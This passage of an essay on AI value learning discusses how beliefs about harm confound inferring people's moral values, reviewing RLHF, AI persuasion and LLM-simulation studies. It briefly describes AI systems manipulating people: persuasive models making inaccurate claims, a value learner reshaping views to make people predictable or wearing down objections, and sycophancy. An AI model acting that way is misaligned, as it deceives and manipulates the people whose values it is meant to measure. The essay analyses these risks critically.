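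Nora's system did something similar when it told her what it was unsure about. Merker and colleagues' calculation assumes that, after such an explanation, people consider only what the robot has mentioned. That may be harmless when the subject is coffee, but Royzman's students stopped giving reasons about rules once an interviewer spoke only of harm. A system that asks people to concentrate on harm may therefore wrongly infer that they care only about harm, unless it also mentions that they might object to the act itself.

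### Learning from choices that rest on false beliefs

Most value learners have worked from people's choices instead of conversations. Rawat and Rust describe the largest published example, in which Google used data from 110 million trips to infer what drivers want and improved the quality of its suggested routes by 16 to 24 percent. A driver who avoids a road because she wrongly thinks it is closed makes the same choice as one who dislikes the road. An error like this may matter little when averaged over millions of trips, but it matters a good deal for a system meant to learn what one person values.

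*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) presents a model that infers a person's preferences, false beliefs and weaknesses together. In one example, Alice walks through a small town to a vegetarian café, but passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. The model can infer that she prefers the café but gives in to temptation at close range, whereas a system that assumed people always do what they prefer would infer that she prefers doughnuts. In another example, someone ate doughnuts on two of three outings, yet the model put a probability of 0.59 on a preference for the café.

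Beth takes a longer route to the café. She may want to avoid the doughnut shop, or she may have hoped to eat at a noodle shop without knowing that it was closed. Both explanations remain possible under the model, and people who saw such routes also gave a range of explanations. Because the route fits a preference and a mistaken belief equally well, more sophisticated inference doesn't show which one explains it. A system that could ask Beth whether she knew the noodle shop was closed would learn more from her answer than from watching several more walks.

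To teach an AI system what they want, people often compare two short clips of its behaviour and say which they prefer. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, point out that such a preference depends on what the person thinks will happen after the clip ends. A chess player may prefer the clip in which the opponent's queen falls, though only because she expects this to lead to a win. They therefore give each clip a score with two parts:

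score = reward during the clip + value expected afterwards

The larger the difference between the two scores, the more likely the person is to choose the higher-scoring clip. A system can separate what the person wants from what they expect by fitting both parts to many choices.

Marklund and Van Roy tested this with two simulated people who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a grid of 25 squares. One wrongly believed the robot could go through a wall and come out on the opposite side, so the two often preferred different clips. The method recovered the same goal from both, but needed about 15,000 comparisons from each to be accurate. People won't answer that many questions about incest, but a system might need far fewer if it could also ask about beliefs.

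They also found a way to speed up the learning, which resembles a stipulation probe. If both clips end in the same place, the value expected afterwards cancels out, so the person's choice depends only on what happens in the clips, whatever they believe about the future. A researcher could try the same with two stories that leave Julie and Mark in the same situation, one in which they have sex and one in which they spend the night playing cards. This would be harder with stories, because people can see where a robot has stopped, but Anna has to trust the writer's account of the siblings' relationship.

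The method has limits that matter for moral judgment. It treats only expectations about what happens after the clip as beliefs, so if Anna thinks that Julie is already suffering during the night in the cabin, the system will record this as part of what Anna values. The proof that the method works also assumes that people expect the events in a clip to have only a temporary effect on the future, but Anna may fear that a single night will change a family permanently.

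People's choices are harder still to interpret while they are working out what is best for them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person whose choices improve over time until they do about as well as the best fixed strategy. Without stronger assumptions, an observer can learn which action such a person prefers in each situation, but nothing about how they rank the other actions. If Anna were making up her mind about incest, a system that watched her could at best learn her eventual verdict, not whether she thinks incest is worse than lying.

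*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that provides some of the evidence that beliefs change people's choices. The paper is about reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of training an AI system on people's comparisons. One group of participants watched a self-driving car obey the law and overtake safely, while another watched it drift across lanes and crash. Both groups then compared pairs of clips in which one car drove faster and the other more cautiously.

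People who had seen the crash favoured the cautious car more often than people who had seen the safe drive. The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from a third group that had watched no such video. Each group had only 46 people, and the analysis used only the answers they were extremely confident about. Still, people had no reason to value safety differently after one video, so those who saw the crash probably favoured caution because they now expected the car to cope badly with risky driving. A system that ignored this difference in expectations would conclude that one group cared more about safety than the other.

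### When correcting a belief changes a value

An AI system can try to correct a belief about harm as well as ask about it. In two experiments published in 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had GPT-4 discuss with people a conspiracy theory they believed and respond to their own reasons for believing it. The conversations reduced belief by 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations, far more than most attempts to correct such beliefs. To find what caused the reduction, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed one feature of the conversation at a time in *Just the Facts*, which reports two experiments with 2,193 people.

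The effect persisted when researchers told people that the AI system would try to change their minds, and when the exchange was presented as a debate. It also persisted when the system only had to inform people, and when it sent each person a single tailored message instead of holding a conversation. It shrank substantially only when the researchers told the system to persuade without facts or arguments.

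This suggests that an AI system could answer Anna's own explanations of the harm, which is encouraging for belief-correction probes. The change is also less likely to have been mainly a demand effect, because people who knew the system's aim responded similarly. But these beliefs were about events such as secret plots, and the experiments did not measure whether anyone's moral judgments changed with them.

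The evidence on political opinions is less reassuring. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. A model told to be as persuasive as it could moved people's agreement by about 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 10.6 points for a model told to concentrate on facts and evidence. Between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

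In this study, conversation worked better than a fixed 200-word message, by 41 percent for GPT-4o. Costello and colleagues' single message probably did so well because it addressed each person's own reasons, which a message written for everyone could not do.

Hackenburg and colleagues also checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims. The training and instructions that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. This is a danger for a value learner. If a false claim convinced Anna that siblings who have sex never suffer, her condemnation would fall to zero just as it would after a true one, and the system would correctly infer that she had no direct objection. The goal of measuring people's values accurately therefore doesn't give a system any reason to tell them the truth, so its designers have to require truthfulness separately.

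In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), fifty-three people in Hong Kong rated the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly. A chatbot then argued that some of the acts were better or worse than the person had said. For the remaining acts, it discussed other things. When it argued for stricter standards, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a nine-point scale, and was 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.1, and was 7.0 two weeks later. People found the chatbot no more convincing when it argued than when it discussed other things.

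The study is small, and only 26 participants had given any rating low enough for the chatbot to argue for strictness. The chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people repeat them. Teng and colleagues say their further analyses rule out this drift as the explanation for their results.

Their title says that the chatbot changed people's values, but the ratings can't show this. The chatbot could have suggested that the manager's relative was likely to improve, or that the other staff would lose faith in the company. Someone who accepted these claims about consequences could change their rating without changing their values. To find out, the researchers would have had to ask people, before and after the conversation, what harm they expected.

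A system that only asks questions seems to have much less influence. Li and colleagues compared the judgments of people whom GPT-4 had questioned with those of people who had only written down their views, and found no difference. With only 20 to 30 people for each topic and method, though, they could have missed a modest effect. They were testing for a known danger, that a system trained to predict people may change them so that they become easier to predict. For example, a value learner could remove most of its uncertainty by persuading everyone to share Anna's view.

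Dandekar and colleagues distinguish calibrating people's beliefs from manipulating them. A developer may show people how an AI system behaves before asking for their preferences, but should choose examples that represent its usual behaviour and don't hide its failures. Under the same rule, a value learner could tell Anna what happens to most siblings who have sex, but could not tell her only about the contented ones.

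This is a sensible rule about honesty, but even a fair sample of true stories can soften a direct objection, as the interviews with happy couples softened Clara's. A system can detect such a change by asking the same stipulated question before and after it presents the evidence. Suppose Clara scores the act at 4 when she imagines it had no chance of causing harm. Evidence about the real chance of harm gives her no reason to change that score, because she has already assumed that chance is zero. If she says 2.5 afterwards, either her values have changed or she is being polite. Either way, the system should use the earlier 4 to estimate her direct objection before the conversation, and it can tell her that her answer has changed.

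David's case calls for more restraint from the system. With an unlimited supply of facts, it could answer every new harm he thinks of and may eventually wear him down, after spending most of the conversation arguing against his objection to incest. But his tendency to replace each harm with a new one is evidence that he objects to the act directly. After two or three rounds, the system would learn more by ending the argument and asking him whether any evidence about harm could make the act acceptable to him.

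### Language models in place of respondents

Researchers can also ask a language model to answer as a person would, which is cheap and spares people from reading offensive stories. A model can answer as a thousand different readers of the story about Julie and Mark in a few minutes. But early evidence suggested that models' answers to moral questions did not closely resemble those of real people. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4 short descriptions of imaginary people and asked it to answer for them. It simulated people well on questions about articles or email addresses, but not on questions about stealing bread.

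Even a model that matched people's average verdicts could produce the wrong result in an experiment. George Gui and Olivier Toubia showed that when a researcher changes one fact in a prompt, the model may respond as if unmentioned facts had changed too. In a simulation of shoppers, for example, if the prompt raises a product's price, the model may treat competing products as more expensive too, and the shoppers will then seem not to mind the increase. Information equivalence fails here, as it does when human readers of an unhappy ending suspect that Mark pressured Julie.

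Adding more background to the prompt could fix some of these assumptions, but it could also lead the model to give the added details more weight than a real person would. Researchers can also ask the same simulated reader dozens of placebo questions, such as whether Mark had bullied Julie as a child, which would tire human participants or make the purpose of the study obvious to them. If the answers differ between the two endings, the researchers know that more than the harm has changed.

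The form of the question also matters. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) kept the moral conflict in a story the same but varied how the story was told and how the model had to respond. For instance, the model gave its verdict before its explanation in some versions and after it in others. These changes altered the verdicts, and in many cases they changed whether the model blamed the person telling the story. Asking in only one way therefore can't establish how a model judges harmless incest, let alone how people judge it. Researchers would need to ask in several ways and report how much the answers vary.

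Language models also have their own version of a demand effect, called sycophancy, which is the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. If a prompt repeatedly stresses that nobody suffered, a sycophantic model may approve of the siblings under the same pressure that led some of Royzman's students to give up their reasons. Researchers could test for this by giving the model de Quidt and colleagues' two opposite messages about the answers they expect. If its verdicts differed widely, that would be a reason not to rely on either.

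A model may also recognise the test. Haidt's story is famous, and a model trained on the papers about it could reproduce their results without judging the story. A new story about a less familiar taboo would be a fairer test, but a model might still recognise that it resembles an experiment and give the answer expected of a participant.

A system that talks only to real people can still depend on simulated ones. To interpret what Nora said, the system had to estimate how often someone like Anna would still call the act wrong when asked to suppose that nobody could suffer. In Choudhury and colleagues' method, a language model makes that estimate by simulating such a person. Suppose the true figure is 20 percent, because many people can't set their belief in harm aside, but the model estimates 2 percent, because the people it simulates always suppose what they are told to. If Nora had answered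 "still wrong" straight away, and the system had ignored politeness, it should have assigned a 16 percent chance to her having only a harm belief. Using the model's estimate, it would have assigned 2 percent.

Choudhury and colleagues tested how well their system worked when its assumptions about the answerer were wrong by having a different language model answer its questions. It still did better than the alternatives. A real person who doubts the story or hides an objection would be a harder test. To get the estimates right for moral questions, developers would have to interview people at length about why they condemn an act, then record how the same people answer the system's short questions.
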